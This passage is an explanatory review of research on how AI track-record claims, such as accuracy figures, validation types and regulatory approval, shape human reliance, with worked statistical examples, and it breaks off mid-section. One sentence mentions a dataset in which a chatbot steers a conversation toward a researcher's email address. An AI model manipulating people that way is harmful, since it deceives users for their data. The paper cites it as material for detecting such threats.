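# How stated evidence about an AI's track record shapes how much people rely on it

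## What a track-record claim says and how reliance is measured

A track-record claim is a statement about how an AI system has performed. It may be an accuracy figure, a sentence about testing, a regulator's approval or a warning. It is often most of what people know about a system before they use it. Researchers in human–computer interaction and psychology run experiments in which they change the claim, keep the system the same, and count how often people follow its advice. The main question is whether people respond to the quality of the evidence behind the claim, and in particular whether it matters to them if a developer tested the system on old records or on new cases as they came in.

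### One tool, five descriptions

The maker of a program that checks chest X-rays for pneumonia could describe it to a doctor as "90% accurate", "90% accurate on 2,000 past cases", "extensively tested", "approved by the regulator" or "not validated on your population", and these could all be true at once.

A doctor who is told that a program is "90% accurate" learns that nine in ten of its answers were right in some earlier test, but not who the patients were, how many there were, or what kind of errors the program made. The kind of error can matter a lot. If 90 of every 100 X-rays in the test showed healthy lungs, a program that answered "clear" every time would score 90% and miss every sick patient.

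"90% accurate on 2,000 past cases" adds the number of cases and the fact that they are in the past. The program got 1,800 cases right and 200 wrong, and the margin of error from chance is about 1.3 percentage points either way (two standard errors, each the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 / 2,000). That margin applies to patients like those 2,000. It doesn't account for a clinic whose patients are different, or for a program that had already seen some of the 2,000 cases during training.

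"Extensively tested" describes effort and gives no result, so it could also describe a program that did badly in a long series of tests. "Approved by the regulator" means that a public authority looked at the program and let the maker sell it, usually for a stated use. The doctor still doesn't know what evidence the authority asked for, how well the program had to perform, or whether her own use is the approved one. "Not validated on your population" means that nobody has tested the program on patients like hers. It may work worse for them, about as well, or better, and she has no figures to tell which.

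Claims of this sort lean on a handful of technical terms.

- Held-out data are cases that the developer keeps out of training and uses to test the finished model. A model can score very well on its own training cases by memorising them, so a score on held-out data is about the least a user should ask for.
- Retrospective validation means testing a system on cases whose outcomes someone had already recorded. For the X-ray program, the developer would pull old images from a hospital archive and compare the program's answers with the diagnoses on file.
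- Prospective validation means fixing the system first and then testing it on new cases as they arise. The outcomes do not exist yet when the test begins, so the developer cannot adjust the program to fit them.
- External validation means testing on data from a place or population that supplied no training data. If the program learned from X-rays taken in Boston, a test in Lagos is external and a test on next month's patients at the same Boston hospitals is not.
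- A randomized trial assigns doctors or patients by lot to work with the program or without it, and then compares the results. It measures whether the program helps, which accuracy alone cannot settle, because doctors may ignore good advice or follow bad advice.

The categories overlap. An external validation can be retrospective or prospective, and held-out data may well come from the same hospital as the training data. A program can score quite differently on different kinds of test.

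### Answer, advice, revision

Reliance means following an AI's advice in a decision, and researchers measure it by what people do. In the usual experiment, the user answers alone, sees the AI's answer, and may then revise. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice, and 20 of them used this sequence or a longer version of it. Without the first answer, researchers can't tell whether a user who ends up with the AI's answer took it from the AI or would have given it anyway.

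Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, used the design to test accuracy claims. They recruited 1,994 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and asked them to predict the outcomes of forty real speed dates. For each date, participants read about the two people, predicted whether one of them wanted to see the other again, saw a model's prediction, and could then change their own. One group read nothing about the model's accuracy. The others read that it had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time when the researchers evaluated it on a large data set of speed daters. These figures were true. The researchers had built four models and tested each on 500 held-out daters, though participants were not told the number or that the data were held out. All four models made identical predictions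 on the forty dates, so any difference between groups in how often they followed the advice, beyond chance, came from the sentence about accuracy.

Yin and colleagues used two measures of how often users followed the AI. The agreement fraction is the share of all cases in which the user's final answer matches the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the user changes to the AI's answer.

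An invented example with ten X-rays shows how the two work. Doctors A and B give the same first answers and see the same advice from the program, but they revise their answers differently.

| X-ray | First answer (both doctors) | AI's answer | Doctor A's final answer | Doctor B's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | right | right | right | right |
| 6 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 7 | wrong | right | switches: right | switches: right |
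| 8 | wrong | right | stays: wrong | switches: right |
| 9 | wrong | right | stays: wrong | stays: wrong |
| 10 | right | wrong | switches: wrong | stays: right |

Each doctor agrees with the program from the start on six X-rays and disagrees on four. Doctor A switches to the program's answer on two of those four, so her switch fraction is 2/4, or 50%. Her final answer matches the program's on 6 + 2 = 8 of the ten X-rays, so her agreement fraction is 80%. Doctor B has the same scores.

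A doctor who never looked at the program's answers would still have an agreement fraction of 60%, because their answers happened to match the program's on six of the ten X-rays. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), call switching the stricter measure because it counts only deliberate changes of mind. The switch fraction also seems to be more sensitive to stated accuracy. In the first half of Yin and colleagues' experiment, before participants learned how well the model was doing, stated accuracy accounted for 6.1% of the variation in the switch fraction and 3.6% of the variation in the agreement fraction. However, the switch fraction is based on fewer cases (four of the ten X-rays in the doctor's example), so one person's score is noisier.

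Neither fraction shows whether a doctor was wise to follow the AI. Doctor A started and finished with six right answers because she corrected one mistake but also gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. Doctor B finished with eight. Raees and Papangelis describe two newer measures that distinguish the doctors. Relative AI reliance is how often a user who was wrong switched to the AI's correct answer, which is 1 in 3 for Doctor A and 2 in 3 for Doctor B. Relative self-reliance is how often a user who was right kept their answer when the AI's advice was wrong, which is 0 in 1 for Doctor A and 1 in 1 for Doctor B. Ten of the 22 experiments in the review used the first measure and nine used the second.

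These scores depend on hindsight because they grade each decision by whether the AI's answer turned out to be right. When a doctor makes the decision, she can only judge how likely the AI is to be right. For her, appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is more likely to be right than she is, and using her own judgment otherwise.

Several features of this literature limit how far its results apply to a clinic. In 20 of the 22 experiments, the participants were novices, mostly lay people or crowd workers, and in seven the AI was simulated. The design also requires every participant to answer before seeing the advice, which many real users never do.

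Some decisions call for a number rather than a choice, and switching is then too crude, since a user can move part of the way. The standard measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (B − A) / (R − A)

Here A is the user's first estimate, R is the recommendation and B is the revised estimate. Suppose a doctor expects a patient to need 10 days in hospital, the program predicts 20, and the doctor revises to 13. She moved 3 days across a 10-day gap, so the weight is 0.3. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it fully.

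*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) reports that studies of this type typically find a mean of 0.3, so people favour their own judgement. It also warns that the mean can hide how people use advice, because someone who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it fully the other 30% also averages 0.3 without ever compromising. Soll and Larrick had earlier found such a mixture, with peaks at 0, 0.5 and 1. To look at each person separately, Love and colleagues gave 89 people a long run of near-identical judgements, estimating the mix of blue and orange in a display. The most common pattern was plain averaging, in which people moved a steady fraction of the way towards the machine's estimate, whether it was near their own or far from it.

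### Why questionnaires and behaviour come apart

Trust is the confidence people say they have in a system, and researchers measure it by questionnaire. Yin and colleagues asked for a rating from one to ten at the end of the experiment, while others use longer questionnaires such as the twelve-item Trust in Automation Scale. But researchers use the word loosely. Yin and colleagues, like Love and colleagues, also describe changed answers as a measure of trust, so a paper with "trust" in its title may be about stated confidence or changed answers.

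Trust and reliance can diverge because they have different causes. People rely on things they distrust when nothing better is available. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) thought human experts knew more than AI, yet they relied on AI because it was easier to approach and always available. One explained, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". Someone can also trust a system but not rely on it because she is more confident in her own answer. Nor can we infer trust from behaviour. As *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out, two people can accept the same advice when only one of them thinks the system is trustworthy.

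In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies of automation that measured both trust and dependence, and found that the correlation between them across people was on average quite low. When experimenters made the automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence. Accuracy claims can also affect reported trust more than behavior. In the data from *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022), stated accuracy accounted for 3.5% of the variation in self-reported trust and 0.8% of the variation in the switch fraction. But in the first half of Yin and colleagues' experiment, it accounted for more of the variation in switching (6.1%) than in self-reported trust (4.9%).

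Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, found a closer link between trust ratings and reliance than the findings above suggest. Their participants, some of them doctors making diagnoses, worked through thirty cases and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10 after each one. The correlation between that rating and the rate of switching at the next disagreement ran from about 0.80 to 0.95. Part of the difference comes from how they calculated it. They pooled everyone's decisions, grouped them by the last trust rating, and correlated the ratings with the average switch rate in each group. Averaging removes most of the scatter between individual decisions, so 0.95 does not mean that one person's rating predicts that person's next choice nearly so well. Timing probably matters too, because a rating given just before a decision is more likely to match it than one given at the end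 of a session. The link is still real, since doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows why such gaps between trust and reliance should be read with caution. Participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity, some after a live chat with an AI chatbot and others after a chat with a person. They rated the chatbot far more trustworthy, by nearly a standard deviation, but average donations were £25.80 after AI advice and £28.30 after human advice, a difference well within chance. The similar donations don't establish that people relied on both advisers equally, because when the advisers named a sum, it was nearly the same, £36.70 for the AI and £35.90 for the humans. Even if people had followed one adviser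 more closely than the other, the donations would have barely differed.

So a trust score is weak evidence about reliance, and even weaker evidence about good judgement. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires about AI use, makes the second point on the grounds that good judgement depends on whether trust changes with evidence about the system's performance. The review also mentions a three-item trust scale that predicts people's intention to rely on a system, but that intention is also self-reported.

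### What conjoint experiments can show

A conjoint experiment, or discrete choice experiment, is a survey in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. Kennedy and colleagues, as summarised by Yin and colleagues, showed people pairs of hypothetical models for predicting whether offenders would commit another crime. The models differed in stated accuracy, the size of the training data and several other properties, and people picked the one they preferred. Because the features vary independently, researchers can estimate how much each one affects the choice with the others held fixed. This is convenient for studying track-record claims because one survey can compare the effects of an accuracy figure, a regulator's approval and a type of validation, whereas the three-step design would need a separate group of participants for every combination.

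People may not do in real life what they choose in a survey. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* notes that invented situations leave out much of what bears on a real decision, and that stated intentions predict behaviour less well when the personal risk is high.

The best-known check of survey experiments against real behavior found a close match. Between 1970 and 2003, many Swiss municipalities held referendums on which immigrants should get citizenship, as MIT News recounts. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compared survey choices with those votes. When respondents judged two immigrants side by side, the estimated effects of the immigrants' characteristics were on average within 2 percentage points of the effects in the referendums.

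The evidence on health choices is more mixed. *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments* pooled studies that compared people's survey choices with what they later did. The surveys correctly predicted the choices of 89% of people who took up an option (sensitivity), but only 52% of those who turned it down (specificity). People say yes more readily in surveys than in life, and the estimates varied a lot between studies.

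Even a perfect prediction of which AI tool people would choose wouldn't show how often they would follow its advice. A doctor could prefer the prospectively validated program in every survey, yet overrule it as often as she would any other when it disagreed with her first reading of an X-ray.

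## What a sensible response to a track-record claim would be

Judging whether people rely on a system too much or too little requires a standard, and the natural one is what a sensible person would do with the same information. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, a short calculation provides most of that standard.

### When to take the AI's answer

Suppose a doctor is right on 60% of X-rays and a program is right on 70%. Suppose too that their errors are independent, so the program does no worse on the X-rays she gets wrong than on the others. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, because there are only two possible answers. The program alone is right on 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% of all X-rays, and the doctor alone on 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%. They therefore disagree on 46%, and the program is right in 28/46 of those disagreements, or 61%. If a is the AI's accuracy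 and h is the user's, the general formula is:

AI's share of disagreements = a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

For a doctor who is right 60% of the time, it gives these results:

| AI's accuracy | Only the AI is right | Only the doctor is right | AI is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 24% | 24% | 50% |
| 70% | 28% | 18% | 61% |
| 90% | 36% | 6% | 86% |

If the doctor knows nothing else about the case, she should switch every time with either the 70% or the 90% program. With the 60% program, it makes no difference whether she switches. The ideal switch fraction therefore jumps from 0 to 100% at the point where the program becomes more accurate than she is, rather than rising in proportion to accuracy.

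Following either program in every disagreement gives more right answers than following the 70% program in some disagreements and the 90% program in more of them, though the second approach may seem more prudent. A doctor who switched to the 70% program's answer in 61% of disagreements, to match its chance of being right in them, would get 66% of her answers right instead of 70%. If she matched the 90% program's chance of being right in the same way, she would get 86% right instead of 90%.

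The rule assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad. Suppose missing a case of pneumonia is ten times as bad as treating a healthy patient. If the doctor sees pneumonia and the program answers "clear", she should defer to the program only if its chance of being right is above 10/11, or about 91%. Even the 90% program falls short of that if its 86% chance of being right when the two disagree also holds for disagreements of this kind.

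### Shared mistakes and private information

In practice, human and AI errors are rarely independent, since an X-ray that is too blurred for the doctor is probably too blurred for the program. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared an AI model with groups of three people on AI safety questions. The groups were right on 62.5% of the items and the model on 65.3%, and their errors had a correlation of 0.41. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) also found a positive correlation, quite a strong one for forecasting questions. Prompting the models to reason differently from people did not reliably remove the correlation.

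Correlation doesn't change which answer the doctor should pick. The cases that both get right cancel out, so the program's lead in disagreements is always a − h, or 10% of all X-rays for the 70% program. But correlation makes the disagreements rarer and more one-sided. With a correlation of 0.41, the doctor and the program would disagree on 28% of X-rays instead of 46%, and the program would be right in 68% of the disagreements instead of 61%. An answer they share would also be less likely to be right, at 71% instead of 78%.

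How sure the doctor feels about a particular case can change her decision. Say she reads 300 X-rays. On 100 of them she feels sure, and she is right on 80. On the other 200 she is guessing, and she is right on 100, so her overall accuracy is still 60%. If the 70% program does equally well on both groups and its errors are independent of hers, it is more accurate than she is only where she is guessing, so her best policy is to switch to its answer in those cases and keep her own in the rest. That gives her 140 + 80 = 220 right answers, compared with 210 if she always follows the program and 180 if she never does. With the 90% program, she should switch even when she feels sure, because she is right in only 80% of those cases.

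*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gives an example of people and AI having different strengths. On a data set called Hidden Agenda, people caught social engineering that the AI missed, such as a chatbot steering a conversation towards a researcher's email address. The AI caught technical threats that people missed, such as suspicious links disguised as educational resources. A user who knew this pattern would know when to keep their own answer despite the AI's disagreement. On most of the other data sets, though, cases where only the AI was right far outnumbered cases where only the person was.

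Private information also makes a gradual response to accuracy more reasonable. A doctor is more confident in some judgments than in others, and a better program is more accurate than she is at more of those confidence levels, so her ideal switch fraction rises as the program improves. The average across doctors of different skill also rises, because a better program outperforms more of them. A smooth rise in switching with stated accuracy therefore doesn't by itself prove that anyone in an experiment is responding badly.

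An accuracy figure also describes the program on its own, while the doctor needs to know what the program adds to what she has already seen. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) call this the marginal value of the AI's information, which is the value of having both sources minus the value of having only the user's own. It can be much smaller or much larger than the value of the AI's information alone.

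Their example of a large marginal value is a rare disease. In an illustration with invented numbers, one patient in 100 has the disease, and a doctor treats only if its probability is above 50%. A positive reading, whether the doctor's or the program's, is 20 times as likely in a sick patient as in a healthy one. One positive reading raises the probability to 17%, too low to treat, but two independent ones raise it to 80%.

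But if the program is reacting to the same shadow on the same X-ray, its reading adds nothing, and the probability is still 17%. A doctor who treats the two readings as independent will believe 80% and treat a patient who is probably healthy. Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect. In their model, AI advice makes decisions worse when the harm from double counting exceeds the marginal value of the AI's information. If the overlap is small, the advice helps even people who make the mistake. With a moderate overlap, a weak AI does harm and a strong one can help. With a large overlap, letting either the human or the AI decide alone is always better.

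### Switching too often, or in the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn this kind of reasoning into a way of scoring experiments. They measure reliance by the switch fraction and compare the user's score, B, with two reference points:

- The rational baseline, R₀, is the score from always following either the user or the AI, whichever is better on average. For the doctor with 300 X-rays and the 70% program, it is 210.
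- The rational benchmark, R, is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and always picks the better one. In the example it is 220, so the doctor and the program can gain at most 10 right answers by working together.

A user can fall short of the benchmark by switching too often or too rarely, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. She can also fall short by switching in the wrong cases, which is discrimination loss. To separate the two, they work out what the ideal decision-maker would score if she had to switch exactly as often as the real user did, but could choose the cases. With Rᵐ for that score, the losses are:

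reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀)

In the example, the doctor and the program disagree on 138 X-rays. She is guessing on 100 of these and sure on 38, so she should switch 100 times. If she switches all 138 times, she gets 210 right. The ideal decision-maker would do no better with 138 switches, so the whole shortfall of 10 is reliance loss. If she switches 100 times but picks the cases at random, she gets about 202 right. She is switching the right fraction of the time, so her shortfall of about 18 is all discrimination loss.

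Appropriate reliance is usually defined more simply, as accepting the AI's advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is not. Raees and Papangelis still used a version of this definition in 2026. Even the doctor's best policy does not meet it, because she would switch to 30 wrong answers where she is guessing and reject 14 correct ones where she is sure.

Guo and colleagues argue that the usual definition also leads to contradictions. When people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they should have followed the AI more. Yet researchers who use the definition often find that most errors came from accepting wrong advice, and conclude that people relied on the AI too much.

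The framework changes how some well-known experiments are interpreted. Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people law school admission questions with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were, and suspected that explanations made people over-rely on it. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people switched more often than was ideal, but that this caused very little of their loss. Most of it came from switching on the wrong questions. In an experiment on predicting re-arrest by Fogliato and colleagues (2021), people who answered before seeing the advice had a smaller reliance loss than people who saw it immediately, but a slightly larger discrimination loss.

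These estimates of discrimination loss may be too high. The main analysis assumes the ideal decision-maker could have known the outcomes in the experiment, which no real person could. Guo and colleagues acknowledge the problem and report that a more cautious method, which groups similar cases, supports the same conclusions.

If discrimination is the larger problem, an accuracy figure can help people decide how often to switch, but its help is limited because it is the same for every case. One of the reanalysed experiments seems to suggest otherwise. Lai and Tan (2019) asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with AI advice. Those who saw the AI's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than those who saw heatmap explanations, and a similar reliance loss. Perhaps they compared the figure with their confidence in their own judgment of each review. But the AI was so much better than people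 at this task that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by rejecting its advice.

### How much evidence is behind the figure

So far we have assumed that the doctor knows how accurate the program is. In practice she knows at most how it did in a test, and she should give less weight to a test on 20 X-rays than to one on 2,000.

Suppose a user starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely for the program, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If the program then gets k of n cases right, she should expect its accuracy to be (k + 1) / (n + 2). For 18 right out of 20, this is 19/22, or 86%, and there is a 95% chance that the true accuracy is between 70% and 97%. For 1,800 out of 2,000, the expected accuracy is 90%, and the 95% range is 89% to 91%.

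For a single yes-or-no decision, only the expected accuracy matters. A doctor who is right 60% of the time should follow either program, even though the first has a wide range. A doctor who is right 88% of the time should follow only the program with the longer record. The range matters more for decisions with lasting effects, such as whether a hospital should buy the program now or test it further.

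Most doctors would already have some idea of how accurate such a program is. A doctor might know that programs of this type are usually about 70% accurate, and give that knowledge as much weight as a test with 14 right out of 20. If she is then told that this program got 18 out of 20 right, she should expect it to be (14 + 18) / 40 = 80% accurate, halfway between her original 70% and the claimed 90%. If she is told it got 1,800 out of 2,000 right, she should expect about 90%, because the new evidence far outweighs what she believed before.

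The source of the claim matters too. If half the programs on the market are 90% accurate and half are 70% accurate, the doctor should expect 80% before she hears anything. If makers advertise "90%" for all of the good programs and half of the poor ones, two in three programs with that claim are good, and she should expect 83%. If makers advertise it for every program, the claim is uninformative and she should still expect 80%. If an independent tester confirms the figure for all the good programs but only one in ten of the poor ones, she should expect 88%. A maker can overstate a program's accuracy without lying, for instance by trying many models and reporting the best score.

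People do discount doubtful figures in roughly this way. Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, describes an experiment with Chip Heath. Participants imagined working in insurance and read that observers put the probability of a defective product at 90%. Of those told they could feel confident about the estimate, 35% guessed that the true probability was lower, compared with 62% of those told it was quite uncertain.

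A claim based on a different population needs another kind of discount. A doctor can calculate part of it if she knows the program's accuracy on healthy and sick patients separately, and what share of her own patients are sick. A program that is right on 95% of healthy lungs and 70% of sick ones scores 90% in a test where one patient in five is sick. In a clinic where half the patients are sick, the same program scores 82.5%.

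The rest of the discount accounts for differences that nobody has measured. Suppose accuracy varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 5 points. Even after a test on 2,000 patients in Boston, a doctor in Lagos should allow for an error of about 10 points either way, and a test on 20,000 Boston patients would barely reduce that. A test on 200 of her own patients would reduce it to about 4 points.

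### Strength and weight

*The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (Griffin and Tversky, 1992) distinguishes the strength of evidence from its weight. Strength is how extreme the evidence is, like the warmth of a letter of recommendation, and weight is how much credence it deserves, like the credibility of the letter's writer (Tversky, 1992, *Decision Under Conflict*). In a track-record claim, the percentage is the strength, and the number of test cases and the tester's reliability determine the weight. Griffin and Tversky proposed that people respond mostly to strength and adjust too little for weight.

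They tested this with an imaginary coin that lands on one side three times in five when someone spins it. Participants did not know which side the coin favoured. They saw the results of some spins and estimated the probability that it favoured heads. The correct answer depends only on how many more heads than tails there were. Five heads in five spins, 11 in 17 and 19 in 33 all have a surplus of five heads, so the correct answer for each is 88%. The median answers were 92.5% for five in five, 64.5% for 11 in 17 and 60% for 19 in 33.

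People who judged AI systems by percentage correct alone would be too impressed by a perfect score on a tiny test. With a uniform prior on accuracy, five right out of five gives an expected accuracy of 86%, below the 90% for 1,800 right out of 2,000.

Later work supports the general finding but finds a smaller effect. Antoniou, Harrison and colleagues (2015), in *Information Characteristics and Errors in Expectations*, repeated the test with 111 people, real dice and bets for money. The gap between judgments that should have been equal averaged 6 points, compared with about 21 in the original. People drew too weak a conclusion from every sample, even the small ones, and the shortfall was worse for larger samples. Benjamin (2019), in *Errors in probabilistic reasoning and judgment biases*, reviewed the wider literature and concluded that people usually infer too little from evidence, even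 from small samples. So the more likely mistake with track records is to give a long one too little credit.

None of these experiments involved an AI system, and the results may depend on how a claim presents the numbers. In *How People Use Statistics* (2025), Kwon, Shleifer and colleagues found that people's probability estimates change when a problem's description changes in irrelevant ways. They argue that people use the statistics attached to the features that stand out and neglect the others. If that's right, people might give more attention to the number of test cases when it is as prominent as the percentage.

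### What users can't know

A fair objection is that real users lack the information this standard assumes. A doctor may never learn how many of her own diagnoses were right. She is even less likely to know how her errors overlap with the program's or how well it does on patients like the one in front of her. Her guesses about these things may also be biased. Tversky's 1990 report includes a study in which students predicted events over the next two weeks with an average confidence of 77% and were right 62% of the time. A student like that would reject advice from a 70% accurate system when she should take it.

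To apply the basic rule, a user with no special knowledge of the case needs only a best guess at whether she or the program is right more often. People also seem to be better at estimating their overall accuracy than their chance of being right on a single question. According to the same report, their overconfidence shrinks greatly or disappears when they estimate overall accuracy.

The benchmark measures how much better decisions could be with better information, so falling short of it doesn't necessarily mean the user is at fault. Some of that information is easy to supply. Guo and colleagues suggest telling people the AI's accuracy on held-out data and the average accuracy of people doing the task. They concede that their measure of discrimination loss can't show whether users misjudged the AI or themselves.

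Researchers often have the figures that users lack. Participants' first answers show how accurate they are on their own, so researchers can calculate how switching to the AI's answer more or less often would have affected their accuracy.

Some comparisons don't need those figures. If researchers randomly assign people to read either "18 of 20" or "1,800 of 2,000", the two groups should be about equally skilled, and the second group should follow the system at least as often as the first. Equal rates would be hard to interpret, because people who are right 60% of the time, for example, should follow the system in both groups. If the first group followed it more often, by more than chance could explain, that would be a mistake whatever their own accuracy was. For claims with no numbers, such as "extensively tested", the standard can provide at most an ordering of this kind.

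## Stated accuracy before and after people see the system work

An accuracy figure is the simplest claim about a system's track record, and the one researchers have studied most. Its effect depends on what people would have assumed without it and on what they learn about the system once they start using it.

### What people assume without a figure

In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) asked people to play a game based on Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted that the player would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted she would take both. The contents were fixed before the player chose, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more. A player who took only Box B was acting as if the AI could predict her choice. Players received no information about the AI's accuracy,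 and no algorithm was actually making predictions.

Players still estimated the AI's accuracy at 62% to 63%, compared with about 50% in a version that used a random generator instead. Between 42% and 45% of players gave up the guaranteed dollar when they thought an AI was involved, while 15% did so when the contents were random.

The accuracy estimates don't explain this very well. Even a player who treats her own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted should take Box B alone only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. At 62% accuracy, Box B alone is worth 0.62 × $3 = $1.86 on average, and both boxes are worth $1 + 0.38 × $3 = $2.14. Players who took one box also gave about the same estimates as players who took two.

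In a further study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the AI's prediction after each one. For some of them, the AI always predicted "both boxes", so anyone who took only Box B saw the prediction fail and won nothing. Fewer people took only Box B as the rounds went on, but 30.6% still did in the last round, twice the rate with the random generator. Naito and Shirado describe the last-round choices as behaviour after five failed predictions, which slightly overstates it, because players had seen only four results by then and the prediction had failed only in rounds where they took Box B alone. But some people do seem to have kept deferring to a system that had just been wrong about them.

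People may expect much more of a system with a more ordinary job. Some researchers who study automated aids think users start out expecting flawless performance, which they call a "perfect automation" schema. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) offers this as a reason users often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is, since each error comes as a shock.

### Three experiments with speed dates

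The main evidence on stated accuracy still comes from the speed-dating study by Yin and colleagues. Halfway through the forty dates in their first experiment, participants saw their own score and the model's. The researchers had chosen the dates so that the model got 16 of the first 20 right, or 80%, whatever accuracy figure participants had read at the start. Participants never learned which predictions were right. Every piece of advice came with a reminder of the stated figure.

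In the first half, people who read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more than people who read 60%, 70% or no figure. Of the 39 statistically significant differences between pairs of groups, 37 were between these two clusters. Giving no figure therefore had about the same effect as giving a low one, which fits the guess of 62% in the Newcomb game, although the tasks are very different.

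The clusters could mean that people treat accuracy figures as either good or bad. They could also reflect the choice of figures, because the gap between 70% and 90% is the widest in the series. Or people may have compared the model's accuracy with their own. Someone who thinks she is right 80% of the time has a reason to follow a 90% model but not a 70% one.

After the feedback screen, the stated figure mattered much less. It accounted for 1.4% of the variation in the switch fraction, down from 6.1%, and 0.8% of the variation in self-reported trust, down from 4.9%. It still affected switching, but mostly between groups whose stated figures were far apart, such as 60% and 95%.

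Half of the participants earned 10 cents for each correct final answer, up to $4 on top of a flat $1.50. Yin and colleagues found no detectable effect of this bonus on reliance or trust, but they warn that the result may not hold for a doctor making a life-or-death decision. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) did find a small benefit from higher stakes. Wrong AI advice lowered people's accuracy by about 17 percentage points when nothing was at stake and by about 11 when something was. The stakes did not detectably change how much the advice reduced "I don't know" answers.

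A score of 80% is only one of many that people might see, so Yin and colleagues ran two more experiments with different scores.

| Experiment | People | Stated accuracy | Model's score on the first 20 dates | Effect of stated accuracy on switching after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,994 | none, 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% | 80% | smaller than before |
| 2, first part | 757 in both parts | 60% or 90% | 55% | not detectable |
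| 2, second part | | 60% or 90% | 100% | clear |
| 3 | 1,042 | 50% or 90% | 55%, 80% or 100% | substantial at every score |

In the second experiment, a claim of 90% accuracy lost its advantage over a claim of 60% once people saw the model get 11 of 20 right, but kept it when they saw the model get all 20 right.

Only the third experiment could measure the effect of the score itself. Everyone saw the same twenty predictions in the second half, 16 of them correct, so the groups differed only in what they had read and seen before. A higher score in the first half led to more switching in the second, whether people had read 50% or 90%.

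The second and third experiments seem to disagree about whether stated accuracy still has an effect after people see the model score 55%. Yin and colleagues suggest the results differ because the third experiment had a wider gap between the two accuracies it stated, which makes an effect easier to detect. It may also matter that a model with 50% accuracy on a yes-or-no question is no better than a coin flip, while a 60% model's advice is still worth something. In either case, the null result in the second experiment is better evidence of a small effect than of none.

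### Three ways to update

Yin and colleagues then asked how individual people had changed their behaviour after the feedback screen. They considered three rules:

- Stated against observed. People follow the model more if it did better than its stated accuracy, and less if it did worse.
- Self against stated. People follow the model more if its stated accuracy is higher than their own score.
- Self against observed. People follow the model more if its score is higher than their own.

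The agreement fraction rose in every group in the second half, even among people who read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate and then saw it get 80% right. By the first rule, those people should have followed it less. The switch fraction also rose in every group, although in three of the four groups given those high figures the rise could have been due to chance.

To separate the other two rules, Yin and colleagues looked at the 176 people whose own score fell between the model's stated accuracy and its score of 80%. For example, someone who read "60%" and got 14 of 20 right should follow the model less under the second rule, because she beat its stated accuracy, and more under the third, because the model's score beat hers. The people who had read 60% increased their switch fraction by 11 to 15 percentage points. Those who had read 70% increased theirs by about 22 points, but there were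 only 30 of them and the increase could have been chance.

So the third rule fits best, with one exception. Some people read that the model was 90% accurate, saw it score 55%, and scored even lower themselves. They didn't follow it any more than before, even though it had done better than they had. Perhaps they were discouraged because it fell short of its stated accuracy.

This analysis was exploratory. Everyone saw a feedback screen, so there is no comparison group to show how much people would have changed without one, for example because they got tired and started accepting the advice. The third experiment partly addresses this problem, because the model's score was assigned at random and made a clear difference.

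Comparing the model's score with one's own is also close to the ideal rule for switching. The feedback screen made this easy by showing both scores side by side. Only 68 of the 1,994 people in the first experiment did at least as well as the model. Almost everyone else would have been right more often in the second half by taking its answer every time, unless they could tell which dates they were good at. Yet the average switch fraction stayed below about 60% in every group. This matches the general finding, described in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), that people depend more on an automated aid when it is more reliable, but by less than the extra reliability warrants.

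### Adding confidence scores

Many systems also give a confidence score for each prediction. Rechkemmer and Yin added these scores to the speed-dating task to see if people would prefer them to the overall figure. Each of their 1,224 participants read that the model was either 60% or 90% accurate, and saw confidence scores that were either always low (0.5 to 0.8) or always high (0.8 to 1). Halfway through, they learned that the model had been right on either 55% or 95% of the first twenty dates.

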